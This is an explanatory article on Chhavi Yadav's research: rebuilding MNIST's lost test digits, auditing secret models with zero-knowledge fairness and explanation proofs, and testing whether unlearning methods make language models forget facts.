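# Chhavi Yadav: career and research in trustworthy machine learning

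## What path took Chhavi Yadav from NYU to a PhD at UC San Diego?

Chhavi Yadav studies trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make models fair, private, explainable, secure and open to checking. Yadav completed a master's thesis in computer science at New York University (NYU) in 2019 and a PhD at the University of California, San Diego in 2025. By April 2026, Yadav held posts at Carnegie Mellon University and the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Yadav's first major project was a reconstruction of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used to test learning programs since the 1990s.

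That project was also Yadav's master's thesis, *Cold Case* (May 2019). Its title page lists Rob Fergus as adviser and Léon Bottou as second reader, but the acknowledgements thank Bottou for advising the research, so the guidance on MNIST seems to have come mainly from Bottou. The two wrote the project up as a paper, Yadav and Bottou's *Cold Case* (2019), for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The paper lists Bottou's affiliations as Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and NYU, and Yadav's as NYU alone, although the data and software are in FAIR's public code repository.

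Yadav then moved to UC San Diego for a PhD under Kamalika Chaudhuri, and their first joint paper appeared in September 2021. In a Bluesky post on 30 May 2025, Yadav (2025) announced a successful thesis defence and thanked Chaudhuri and the committee members Sanjoy Dasgupta, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick and Tara Javidi.

### Trust, audits and test sets

Laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation call for privacy and explainability in models that affect people's lives. Researchers have proposed many technical methods to meet these demands. Yadav calls most of these methods brittle in a short research statement, *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), and much of Yadav's research since 2019 has been about whether particular methods work.

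In an audit, someone other than a model's owner checks whether the model has a required property. The auditor typically doesn't see the model's inner workings, so they send it inputs and use its answers to estimate, for example, how fairly it treats two groups of applicants. The estimate depends on which inputs the auditor picks, and the owner can replace the model after the audit. Yadav later tried to remove these weaknesses with cryptographic proofs in the systems FairProof and ExpProof.

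A simpler check is to use a test set. Researchers split their data in two, train a model on one part and measure its errors on the other. Because the model has not seen the test examples, its error rate on them estimates how it will do on new data of the same kind. The estimate becomes less reliable if researchers look at the score, adjust the model and test again, because they gradually fit their choices to the quirks of those particular examples. According to statistical theory, test sets should therefore be kept private, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts this history and describes it as rather surprising that the practice worked at all.

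Hundreds of publications had reported ever better results on the same 10,000 MNIST test digits, and many researchers suspected that the newer results meant little. Yadav calls this suspected decay "testing set rot" in the thesis, and MNIST was an obvious place to look for it. Measuring it requires fresh test digits from the same source as the old ones, and such digits had once existed for MNIST.

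### How the recipe for MNIST went missing

In the early 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a large collection of handwritten characters. Two thousand Census Bureau employees had written the training set, and 500 high school students had written the test set. The students' digits were substantially harder to read, so a program trained on the employees' writing was tested on a different kind of data. In 1994, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges mixed the two groups' digits to make comparable training and test sets of 60,000 digits each. They then cut the test set to 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to process more. They never released the other 50,000 and eventually lost them.

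The surviving description was two paragraphs in a 1994 paper by Bottou, Cortes and colleagues. Bottou had joined the effort that summer, after the dataset was finished. The paragraphs are fairly precise about which digits were chosen. The digits of the first 250 students went into the new training set and those of the other 250 into the new test set. Employees' digits, taken from stated starting points in the old training set, brought each set up to 60,000. But following this recipe gives one zero too many and one eight too few in the training set. The paragraphs also put the number of students' digits at 58,527, when it is actually 58,646.

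The paragraphs are much vaguer about how the creators processed the images. NIST's originals are black-and-white, 128 by 128 pixel pictures. In MNIST, each digit fits a 20 by 20 box of grey pixels inside a 28 by 28 image, with the digit's centre of gravity in the middle. The paragraphs leave out how the creators cropped the originals, which stray specks they ignored, how they shrank the pictures and how they rounded the centre's position.

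### Rebuilding the digits

Yadav and Bottou also had a lead in Lush, an old programming language descended from neural network software of the 1980s, which still contained an unusual routine for resizing images. Standard methods interpolate between neighbouring old pixels to produce a new one, while the Lush routine computes exactly how much each old pixel overlaps each new one. Using this routine and the published description, they produced a first version that behaved much like MNIST in experiments, but they could not reliably match each rebuilt digit to its original. Many handwritten digits have nearly the same shape, so matching them depends on finer details such as the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes.

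Yadav and Bottou started from a few digits they could match. The lightest zero in the rebuilt training set, for example, matched the lightest zero in MNIST's. They adjusted the centring and resizing until the edge pixels of such pairs agreed, which gave a second version. The images were now close enough that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two of them, allowing for small shifts, reliably indicated a match. They could then run the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two sets one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible.

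Most of the resulting pairs were good, but the two learned more from the bad ones. They inspected the worst matches to work out what MNIST's creators had done differently, then corrected the code and ran the pairing again. Among other puzzles, this explained the surplus zero, a duplicate in NIST's collection that MNIST's creators had noticed and removed. The two produced three more versions before they stopped and named the result QMNIST. They describe the hunt as "surprisingly addictive" and admit that it was an excuse to put off urgent work.

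The rebuilt images are very close to the originals but not identical. Of the 60,000 training digits, 147 are shifted by one pixel because a tiny error in the centre of gravity changed the rounding. Once those shifts are corrected, no pixel differs by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Yadav and Bottou also trained LeNet5, a neural network from the 1990s, on the original training digits. It misread 0.82% of the original test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions. They had tuned their reconstruction procedure on training images only, so the agreement on the test digits is evidence that it matches the original one.

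Yadav and Bottou also found decades-old defects in MNIST. A rounding error leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre, and a program trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test. In the original order of the training set, about half the images in a typical batch of consecutive digits come from a single writer, so they advise shuffling the images first. MNIST also has too many pixels of value 128 and too few of value 255, and they could not think of a plausible procedure that would produce this.

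QMNIST expands the MNIST test set from 10,000 digits to 60,000. The first 10,000 are reconstructions of the original test digits, and the other 50,000 are reconstructions of digits that had been lost. The dataset also links every digit to its source in NIST's collection and to an identifier for the person who wrote it, so researchers can test, for instance, how well a program reads digits by someone whose handwriting was not in its training data. LeCun welcomed the dataset on Twitter, and Synced used his words as the headline of its 2019 article, *MNIST Reborn, Restored and Expanded*. NeurIPS selected the paper for a spotlight presentation.

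### Had the old test set worn out?

Benjamin Recht and colleagues had asked the same question in 2018 and 2019 about two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gathered new test images by imitating the original procedure and found that models made more errors on them but ranked in mostly the same order. They could not rule out that the new photographs were harder. Yadav and Bottou were better able to rule this out because their 50,000 digits came from the same set from which MNIST's creators had taken the official 10,000.

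The thesis covered four types of classifier. Nearest neighbours labels a digit according to the most similar training digits. A support vector machine draws boundaries between the classes. The other two were a simple neural network with one hidden layer and LeNet5, a convolutional network, which is designed for images. For the conference paper, Yadav and Bottou added two modern convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and four strong models that others had published for an online MNIST challenge. The table gives error rates after training on the original MNIST digits, with 95% margins. The last row shows the best challenge model, which combines three networks.

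| Classifier | Official 10,000 test digits | 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (3 neighbours) | 2.95% (±0.34) | 3.19% (±0.16) |
| Simple neural network (800 hidden units) | 1.61% (±0.25) | 2.02% (±0.13) |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% (±0.24) | 1.80% (±0.12) |
| LeNet5 | 0.82% (±0.2) | 1.08% (±0.1) |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% (±0.13) | 0.51% (±0.06) |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% (±0.12) | 0.53% (±0.06) |
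| Best challenge model | 0.24% (±0.10) | 0.32% (±0.05) |

Every model did worse on the recovered digits. Error rates rose by at most 0.41 percentage points, but for accurate models this was a large proportional increase. VGG-11's error rate was over 40% higher than on the official test. The ranking of the models barely changed. The best model stayed first, while VGG-11 swapped places with ResNet-18, and LeNet5 with one of the weaker challenge models. Each of these pairs had been only 0.04 points apart on the official test. The number of neighbours and the support vector machine settings that worked best on the official test also worked best on the recovered digits. For the simple neural network, the best size changed from 700 hidden units to 1,100, but all sizes from 300 upwards performed about equally well.

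It is less clear that overuse caused the extra errors. The official 10,000 were not drawn purely at random from the 60,000. Yadav and Bottou found that 4,999 of them are consecutive, very clean images written by only 48 Census Bureau employees. The recovered digits may therefore be slightly harder, regardless of how researchers used the old ones. Nearest neighbours has very little to tune, and its error rate also rose, though by less than the margin of error.

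Why should rankings last longer than scores? Yadav and Bottou's answer is that two classifiers face the same digits. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 digits wrong. Its error rate is 1%, with a margin of 0.2 points either way, because another sample might have contained more hard digits or fewer. When one compares two classifiers on one sample, most of that luck cancels out: a hard digit tends to be hard for both. Only the digits on which exactly one of them fails carry information about which is better. Let *a* be the number that only the first gets wrong and *b* the number that only the second gets wrong. Then the first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

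*a* − *b* ≥ 1.7 × √(*a* + *b*).

In their worked example, the first classifier makes 200 errors and the second 170, with *a* = 40 and *b* = 10. The difference of 30 is well above the threshold of about 12. Repeated testing requires a higher threshold, since some of many comparisons will look convincing by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of comparisons. With that correction, the difference in the example would still be significant as one of up to 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin on the first classifier's own error rate grows to 2% ± 0.5 points, a range that includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

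The correction in this calculation assumes that researchers fix all their comparisons in advance, but in practice each new model builds on the results of the last. Yadav and Bottou acknowledge this and refer to statistical learning theory for a fuller treatment, in which a similar correction applies. The pairing argument helps explain the stable rankings, but the main evidence for them is the experiment.

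Other evidence supports this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one set of held-out data but were ranked on a second set, used only once. On Bottou's page about the MNIST paper, Yadav and Bottou conclude that data that change over time are a far greater danger than overusing a good test set. The one conspicuous outlier in their results, a support vector machine with a setting that makes it sensitive to minute differences in pixel values, fits that view. Bernhard Schölkopf suggested that it had picked up the slight mismatch between the original and rebuilt images.

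The stability that Yadav and Bottou measured on MNIST does not carry over to language model benchmarks. MNIST has a single task, and everyone trains on the same digits. Language models train on vast collections of web text that may include material close to the test, and benchmark designers often combine many tasks into one ranking. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders.

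### Other papers up to 2023

Yadav was second author of another paper from her NYU period, *On the design of convolutional neural networks for automatic detection of Alzheimer's* (Liu, Yadav and colleagues, 2019). Their network used brain scans to classify patients as healthy, mildly impaired or diseased with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the better of two standard networks that they trained on the same patients. Mild impairment remained hard to identify.

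Yadav's first paper with Chaudhuri, *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), examined a common way to explain a model's decision, which is to show the training examples most similar to the case in question. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether those examples matter by deleting them and retraining the model. On CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the predictions changed, but deleting 20 examples had no more effect than deleting one. They did not report a retraining run with nothing deleted, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for many of the changes.

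In 2023 Yadav co-wrote *Keeping Up with the Language Models* with the IBM researchers Ioana Baldini (the first author), Payel Das and Kush Varshney. The paper is about auditing models that judge whether one sentence follows from another for social bias. They used language models to help write harder test questions, enlarging an existing benchmark from about 2,300 items to 12,860. They also proposed new bias measures, because the old scores hid differences between groups by averaging them and counted some ordinary mistakes as bias.

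## How can outsiders check a model that its owner keeps secret?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan. It keeps the network's weights secret for legal reasons and to stop competitors from copying them. A rejected applicant suspects that gender affected the decision but sees only the refusal.

An ordinary audit would not be enough, because its result depends on the auditor's test cases (the reference dataset). The bank could also swap the network afterwards or use different networks for different customers, and its answers to the auditor would leak information about the secret network. Yadav first studied how many queries an auditor needs, then worked on cryptographic proofs that customers can check without an auditor.

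### How explanations can shorten an audit

Several researchers had suggested that auditors ask for explanations as well as decisions, but it was unclear how much the explanations would help. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked this out for some simple models.

In their framework, the auditor picks an input, and the owner returns the model's decision and an explanation of it. The auditor repeats this until they can say whether the model has a given property. The property in the paper is feature sensitivity, which means that changing one feature alone can change the decision. For example, an auditor might check whether a loan model's decision can change with an applicant's home postcode, which can stand in for race.

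Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature matters for a share ε of all pairs, the auditor needs to try about (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs to find one where it matters with probability 1 − δ. If it matters for one pair in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for 95% confidence.

Counterfactual explanations can reduce this to a single query. A counterfactual is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The shortest route from an input to the other side of the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight. So if the input and its counterfactual have the same postcode, the postcode's weight is zero and the model ignores it.

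Anchors, another kind of explanation, are less reliable. An anchor is a box around the input within which all or nearly all inputs get the same decision. In the worst case, the box extends away from the threshold, so the auditor learns no more than from the decision alone. With more typical boxes, an auditor of a model trained on the Adult income dataset needed less than half as many queries as without anchors.

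A decision tree reaches a decision through a chain of tests, so the natural explanation is the chain that the input followed. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but the average was much lower in the experiments. Auditing a 1,030-node tree trained on credit defaults took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. On a forest cover dataset, random testing needed only 9 to 17 queries, so there was little room for improvement.

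These results assume that the owner is truthful. If the owner answers every query using a model other than the one being audited, the auditor cannot detect it. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test an anchor by sampling points inside it, but this takes more queries than random testing without explanations. The efficient audits also reveal a lot about the model. For a linear classifier, the one counterfactual that is enough to audit it also reveals all its weights, up to a common scale. Yadav and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this leak, and Yadav's next system uses them.

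### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a string that the bank computes from its weights and publishes before it serves any customers. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, a property cryptographers call hiding. The commitment is also binding, meaning the bank cannot find a second set of weights that fits the same string, so if it swaps its model later, the new one will not match.

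A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover, here the bank, convince a verifier, here the customer, that some secret data pass a publicly known test. For example, a prover can show that a logical formula has a solution without revealing any part of the solution. Such a proof system has three properties:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement can always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
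- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

With both tools, the bank can prove a statement about the weights it has publicly committed to. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for a very wide class of statements, but producing one can take orders of magnitude more computation than the original calculation. Much of the work is therefore finding a statement about fairness that takes little computation to prove.

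### FairProof's certificate for one applicant

Yadav and Chaudhuri designed such a statement for neural networks with Amrita Roy Chowdhury, a privacy and security researcher then at UC San Diego, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. They described it in *FairProof*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

FairProof gives each customer a certificate of local individual fairness, the idea that people similar to the customer should get the same decision. Let *f* be the model, *x\** the applicant and *d* a measure of distance between people. The model is fair to the applicant within radius ε if, for every possible person *x*,

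*d*(*x*, *x\**) ≤ ε implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x\**).

The ideal certificate is the largest ε for which this holds. FairProof uses the straight-line distance between standardised features, leaving out the sensitive ones. Two people who differ only in gender are therefore at distance zero, and the model must treat them alike.

The certificate's usefulness depends on how this distance is measured. If postcode counts as an ordinary feature, two applicants from different neighbourhoods may be far apart, so a model that penalises one neighbourhood can still receive a large radius. The definition allows a domain expert to choose another distance, but FairProof's algorithm and experiments weight all non-sensitive features equally.

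To compute the fairness radius, Yadav and colleagues borrowed from research on the robustness radius, which is how far an input can move before the model's decision changes. Once the sensitive feature is fixed at one value, the fairness radius is the same as the robustness radius in the remaining features. FairProof computes this radius for each possible value and takes the smallest. With several sensitive features, it goes through every combination of their values.

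Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensitive feature has three values, A, B and C, and the bank's model would refuse the applicant under all of them. The distance to the nearest approval is 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.7 for C. The certificate is the smallest of these, 0.4, so anyone whose other features lie within 0.4 of the applicant's would also be refused, whatever their value of the sensitive feature.

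The example holds only if all three decisions agree. If the model would approve the same applicant under B, the true radius is zero, because changing the sensitive feature alone flips the decision. The paper's pseudocode takes the smallest of the three distances but lists no step for comparing the decisions, so an implementation needs to add one.

### Finding the radius and proving it

FairProof works on fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible applicants into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each region, the same units are active and the network behaves like a linear function. The decision boundary runs along some of the sides, so the radius is the distance to the nearest of those sides.

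The number of sides can grow exponentially with the number of units, so measuring the distance to every side is infeasible. FairProof instead uses GeoCert, a search method that Matt Jordan and colleagues published in 2019. It starts in the applicant's own region, measures the distance to each side and queues the sides, nearest first. It then takes the nearest side. If that side lies on the decision boundary, the search ends. Otherwise it crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's sides to the queue and again takes the nearest.

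GeoCert normally finds the exact distance to a side with an optimisation program, which would be very expensive to verify in a zero-knowledge proof. FairProof replaces it with the distance to the infinite flat surface that contains the side. If the surface consists of the points where *a* · *x* = *b*, this distance is

|*b* − *a* · *x\**| / ‖*a*‖,

which takes only simple arithmetic. The side is part of the surface, so it cannot be nearer than the surface itself. The radius may therefore come out too small but never too large. In the illustration above, the bank might end up certifying 0.35 instead of 0.4.

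The bank can prove specific facts about the calculation instead of proving all of it from scratch. It proves that the search started in the right region, that the distances are correct and that each step took the nearest side in the queue. It proves that two regions are neighbours by showing that exactly one unit switches between them. To prove that the last side is on the decision boundary, it shows that the network's scores for the two decisions are equal at a point on that side. Finally, it proves that the certificate is the smallest of the radii and that the decision sent to the customer came from the committed weights. The bank can prepare some of these proofs before any customer arrives.

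The customer learns the decision, the certified radius and the number of sides the search visited. The paper acknowledges that revealing this last number leaks a little information. The network's architecture is also public. Yadav and colleagues relied on existing work for the commitments and did not implement them.

### What FairProof costs and what it leaves open

The experiments used three standard datasets: Adult (income), Default Credit (loan defaults) and German Credit (loan applications). The sensitive feature was gender in the first two and foreign worker status in the third. The table gives average proving times over 100 random test cases, measured on one Intel i9 processor without parallel computing.

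| Dataset and units in the two hidden layers | Proving time per query | Proving time in advance | Sides visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (2, 4) | 1.17 min | 0.67 min | 13 |
| Default Credit (2, 4) | 2.08 min | 1.11 min | 25 |
| Default Credit (4, 2) | 3.52 min | 2.31 min | 28 |
| Adult (8, 2) | 3.94 min | 1.34 min | 38 |
| Adult (4, 2) | 3.94 min | 1.72 min | 41 |
| German Credit (4, 2) | 4.90 min | 3.61 min | 40 |

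The paper's headline figures, 1.17 minutes and a 43.5 KB certificate, are for German Credit, and the time is for the fastest network in the table. The other German Credit network also has six hidden units but takes four times as long because the search visits three times as many sides. The customer can check a proof in seconds.

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the radius separates fair models from unfair ones. Earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness, so they trained some networks with regularisation, which discourages overfitting, and some without. The regularised networks had larger radii. This is fairly weak evidence about fairness, because regularisation tends to smooth a network's decisions and could widen the radii whether or not it makes the network fairer.

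All these networks are tiny. The paper says that FairProof may be infeasible for very large models and suggests checking only their final layers. Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, criticize this limit more sharply, noting that FairProof takes about four minutes per query for a network with 130 parameters. Their system adds about a quarter of a second to each customer's query and leaves the computationally heavy proofs for a later audit, which takes under ten seconds per query even for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

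OATH proves group fairness, for example that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than a set amount. A bank could meet that standard and still refuse a woman whom it would have approved if she were a man. FairProof's certificate covers her case but doesn't compare approval rates between groups. It also sets no minimum radius, so a bank can issue a valid proof that guarantees her very little fairness.

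*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a July 2026 review by Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, compares nine systems for certifying secret models. FairProof has one advantage in this comparison, which is that it computes each certificate around a real customer and so avoids the problems of using a reference dataset. But for the same reason, it guarantees nothing about fairness before deployment, so a regulator who wants to approve a bank's model in advance would need something else.

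Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) built *AudiFair* for that purpose. Three of them also worked on the review. AudiFair uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs too, and generates its test data in a way that neither side can manipulate. For 10,000 test cases and a model made of 100 small decision trees, proving takes 42 seconds and verification takes 2. FairProof takes about 70 seconds for a single applicant on its fastest network. These times are only a rough guide to which method is more efficient, because the models differ and AudiFair certifies how a model does on a whole test set, while FairProof certifies how it treats people close to one applicant.

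### ExpProof and honest explanations

An applicant may care less about a radius than about why the bank rejected them. Regulations often require explanations, but a bank has a reason to give a false explanation, since the applicant could use a true one to prove discrimination in court. *ExpProof* (2025) addressed this conflict of interest. Yadav and Stanford's Evan Laufer are joint first authors, and Boneh and Chaudhuri are the other two authors.

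A dishonest bank could compute the explanation from a different model, or tune the explanation method until a discriminatory decision looks harmless. Customers could pool their explanations and look for contradictions, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this may take a prohibitively large number of queries, especially when the model has many features. With ExpProof, the bank must prove that it ran an agreed method correctly on the committed model.

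The method is LIME, a popular way to explain single decisions. LIME samples points around the applicant, runs the model on each one and gives nearby points more weight. It then fits a simple linear model to these decisions, with a penalty that pushes unimportant coefficients to zero. The features with the largest remaining coefficients are the explanation.

Several of these steps are awkward to prove. The sampling is random, so a bank could keep drawing until it got points that suited it. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number in advance and the customer sends another. The two numbers together determine the sample, so neither side controls it. LIME also weights points with an exponential function, which proof software does not support, so ExpProof looks up the values in a table.

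Fitting the linear model is an optimisation problem, and ExpProof checks the bank's answer instead of solving the problem inside the proof. Every problem of this type has a related problem, called the dual, whose value never exceeds the lowest penalised error any linear model could achieve. The bank supplies a solution to both problems. If the penalised error of its linear model is only slightly above the dual value, that error must be close to the lowest possible.

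Yadav and colleagues tried four versions of LIME, using two ways of sampling, each with and without the distance weights. They also built BorderLIME for applicants far from the decision boundary, because the points sampled around such an applicant may all get the same decision, leaving no change in decision for LIME to explain. BorderLIME steps outwards from the applicant in several directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed.

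They tested neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six decision trees, on the same three datasets as FairProof. The table gives averages for the version they recommend, which samples from a bell curve and leaves out the distance weights. Each explanation used 300 sampled points.

| Model and method | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
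| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.25 KB |

They measured fidelity as the share of nearby points on which the explanation's linear model and the real model agree. The four versions of standard LIME did about equally well on neural networks, so the versions that need less computation lost little fidelity. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as standard LIME and sometimes more so. Raising the number of sampled points to 5,000 improved fidelity, and BorderLIME then consistently beat standard LIME on neural networks. The results for random forests were similar, with BorderLIME equal or better. The paper reports no proving times for 5,000 points.

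ExpProof would not stop a bank from training a model that makes biased decisions but gets innocuous explanations from LIME, because the proofs for those explanations would be valid. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model. A correct run of LIME also doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since its linear model may fit the bank's model poorly even for similar applicants.

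## Do methods for forgetting facts, tracing data and protecting privacy work as promised?

A proof that a model's owner ran a method correctly, such as ExpProof's, is of little use if the method doesn't do what people expect. In three papers from 2024 and 2025, Yadav and others at UC San Diego tested whether methods meet such expectations. The paper that has led to the most follow-up work tests whether language models forget the facts that their owners try to delete.

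A model's owner may need to delete facts from it because European law lets people ask companies to erase their personal data, or because the model may have learned copyrighted text or instructions for building weapons. Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted material is very expensive. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the trained model so that it no longer holds the chosen data or facts. Researchers usually test the result by asking the model about the deleted facts and about others it should still know.

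### Why deleting one fact may not be enough

Yadav is the second author of *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (October 2024). Ruihan Wu of UC San Diego is the first, and the other two are Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Chaudhuri. In the paper's example, a model has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. After unlearning, it no longer gives that answer, but it still holds the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who obtains both facts can work out the deleted one.

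To make this precise, let *K* be the set of facts a model holds and *R* a set of logical rules, such as "a husband's child is also his wife's child". The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains the facts in *K* and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as often as needed. Let *k* be the target fact and *U* the set of facts that the model actually loses during unlearning. The method has deeply unlearned *k* if

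*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*),

meaning that *k* no longer follows from the remaining facts.

A minimal deep unlearning set, *U\**, is a set of facts whose removal achieves this with nothing to spare: if the model kept any one of them, *k* would follow again. A target can have many such sets, because there are often several places to break a chain of reasoning. Wu, Yadav and their co-authors score a method against whichever set it came closest to removing:

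Recall = the largest value, over all *U\**, of |*U* ∩ *U\**| / |*U\**|

Accuracy = |(*K* \ *U\**) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U\**|

Recall is the share of necessary deletions that the method made. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

Suppose a model holds ten facts, consisting of the target, two facts about Xavier, the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and six facts about other people. The target follows from the mother fact alone, or from the two Xavier facts together. A minimal set to delete therefore contains the target, the mother fact and one of the Xavier facts. If a method deletes the target, the fact about Wyatt's father and one unrelated fact, it has made two of the three necessary deletions, so recall is 2/3 (0.67). The model keeps six of the seven facts outside the minimal set, so accuracy is 6/7 (0.86). Despite these fairly high scores, the target still follows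 from the mother fact. A method has deeply unlearned its target only when recall is 1.

### What happened to the invented families

Wu, Yadav and their co-authors built a benchmark about 100 fictitious people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (each person's birth year, birthplace and job) and 48 rules. To make the families more realistic, the team usually gave children their father's surname and often a parent's birthplace, and gave people jobs that existed in their lifetimes. The team chose five facts to delete for each of 11 family relationships, 55 in total.

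They trained four existing language models on these facts and then had each model unlearn one target at a time. The models were GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the larger Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. The team compared four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the target text less likely.
- Negative preference optimization also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model can drift from the original.
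- Task vector first trains a copy of the model on the target until it overfits. It then takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and moves the original in the opposite direction.
- Who's Harry Potter also uses an overfitted copy, but subtracts from the probabilities of the next word instead of from the weights.

Each method has a setting that makes it delete more aggressively, but this also removes other knowledge. The table gives the accuracy that remained once recall was at least 0.8, averaged over the 55 targets. These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper.

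| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Even in the best result, 0.77, the model lost nearly a quarter of its other facts, roughly 160, to forget one. Because the target fact can still be deducible at a recall of 0.8, the table, if anything, overstates how well the methods work.

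Gradient ascent could delete the target fact alone without much other damage. The related facts caused the difficulty, because deeply unlearning one target can require removing more than ten facts. Damage was greatest among facts close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the facts about families.

Who's Harry Potter did badly because it lowers a word's probability only if the overfitted copy of the model favours that word more than the original does. Past a certain point, increasing the setting that controls the size of this reduction deletes nothing more. Recall did not rise even when the team set it to 100 million.

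The other three methods generally did better on the larger models. Wu, Yadav and their co-authors suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, so related facts are more likely to disappear together. Four models from different families are too few to test this hypothesis.

The team revised the paper in November 2025, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, accepted it for 2026. In the revision, the team calls the benchmark Eval-DU and adds Success-DU, another measure of how well a method removes the target. They also add tests on MQuAKE, an existing dataset of real-world facts in which the deductions take one step. They reach much the same conclusion, that methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too many unrelated facts.

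### How far the result reaches

The four methods were tested on a task they were not designed for. They received the target fact but not the rules, so they could not identify which other facts to remove. An owner who knew the rules could work out a minimal deep unlearning set and delete all of it, but in practice nobody has a full list of the facts in a language model or of the rules that connect them.

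The rules also treat some likely inferences as certain. The two remaining facts make it likely that Camila is Wyatt's mother, but he could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. It also isn't obvious that a company should delete a marriage from its model because someone asked it to delete a parent. The definition treats every minimal set as equally good, but the people those facts describe might prefer one set to another.

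Finally, the models are small and old, so results on current models could differ in either direction. Current models may lose related facts together more reliably, but they are also better at reasoning from the facts that remain.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, dealt with the strictness of the rules. They represented what a model knows about a target as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and scored each fact by the model's confidence in it. A strong language model then judged whether the target could still be inferred from the graph. They compared its judgments with people's, and found that the usual tests overestimate how much models forget. This supports the deep unlearning result under more realistic conditions, but it is not an independent check, because Wu and Chaudhuri worked on both papers.

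Other teams have found similar problems. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 methods also made models forget facts that were rephrased, reversed or reachable by a single step of reasoning. A reversed question might ask who Wyatt's mother is instead of who Camila's child is. Models often still gave the answers. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that questions requiring several steps of reasoning can recover facts that a model had supposedly forgotten. Here the model itself makes the deduction, whereas Wu, Yadav and their co-authors applied the rules outside the model. Such facts can therefore leak even to users who don't piece them together themselves.

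How the training text phrases and groups facts also affects how well a model can unlearn them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) extended Eval-DU, which they describe as having 862 facts, with several phrasings of each fact and with longer passages that combine many facts. Facts learned in three phrasings were harder to delete than facts learned in one. But when the facts to be kept also came in three phrasings, unlearning worked better overall. Deletion was hardest when the unwanted fact shared a passage with facts to be kept, and easier when each fact had its own sentence or when the whole passage was to be deleted.

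This suggests that benchmarks made of short, separate statements may be too easy. Web pages and biographies mix many facts in one passage, and a person may want only their address removed. Wu and colleagues advise developers to paraphrase their training data and to keep the rest of it separate from facts they may later have to delete. Both steps must happen before training, so they don't help with existing models. The experiments also tested only facts learned in a later round of training, not during the original training on web text.

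### Can the tests themselves be trusted?

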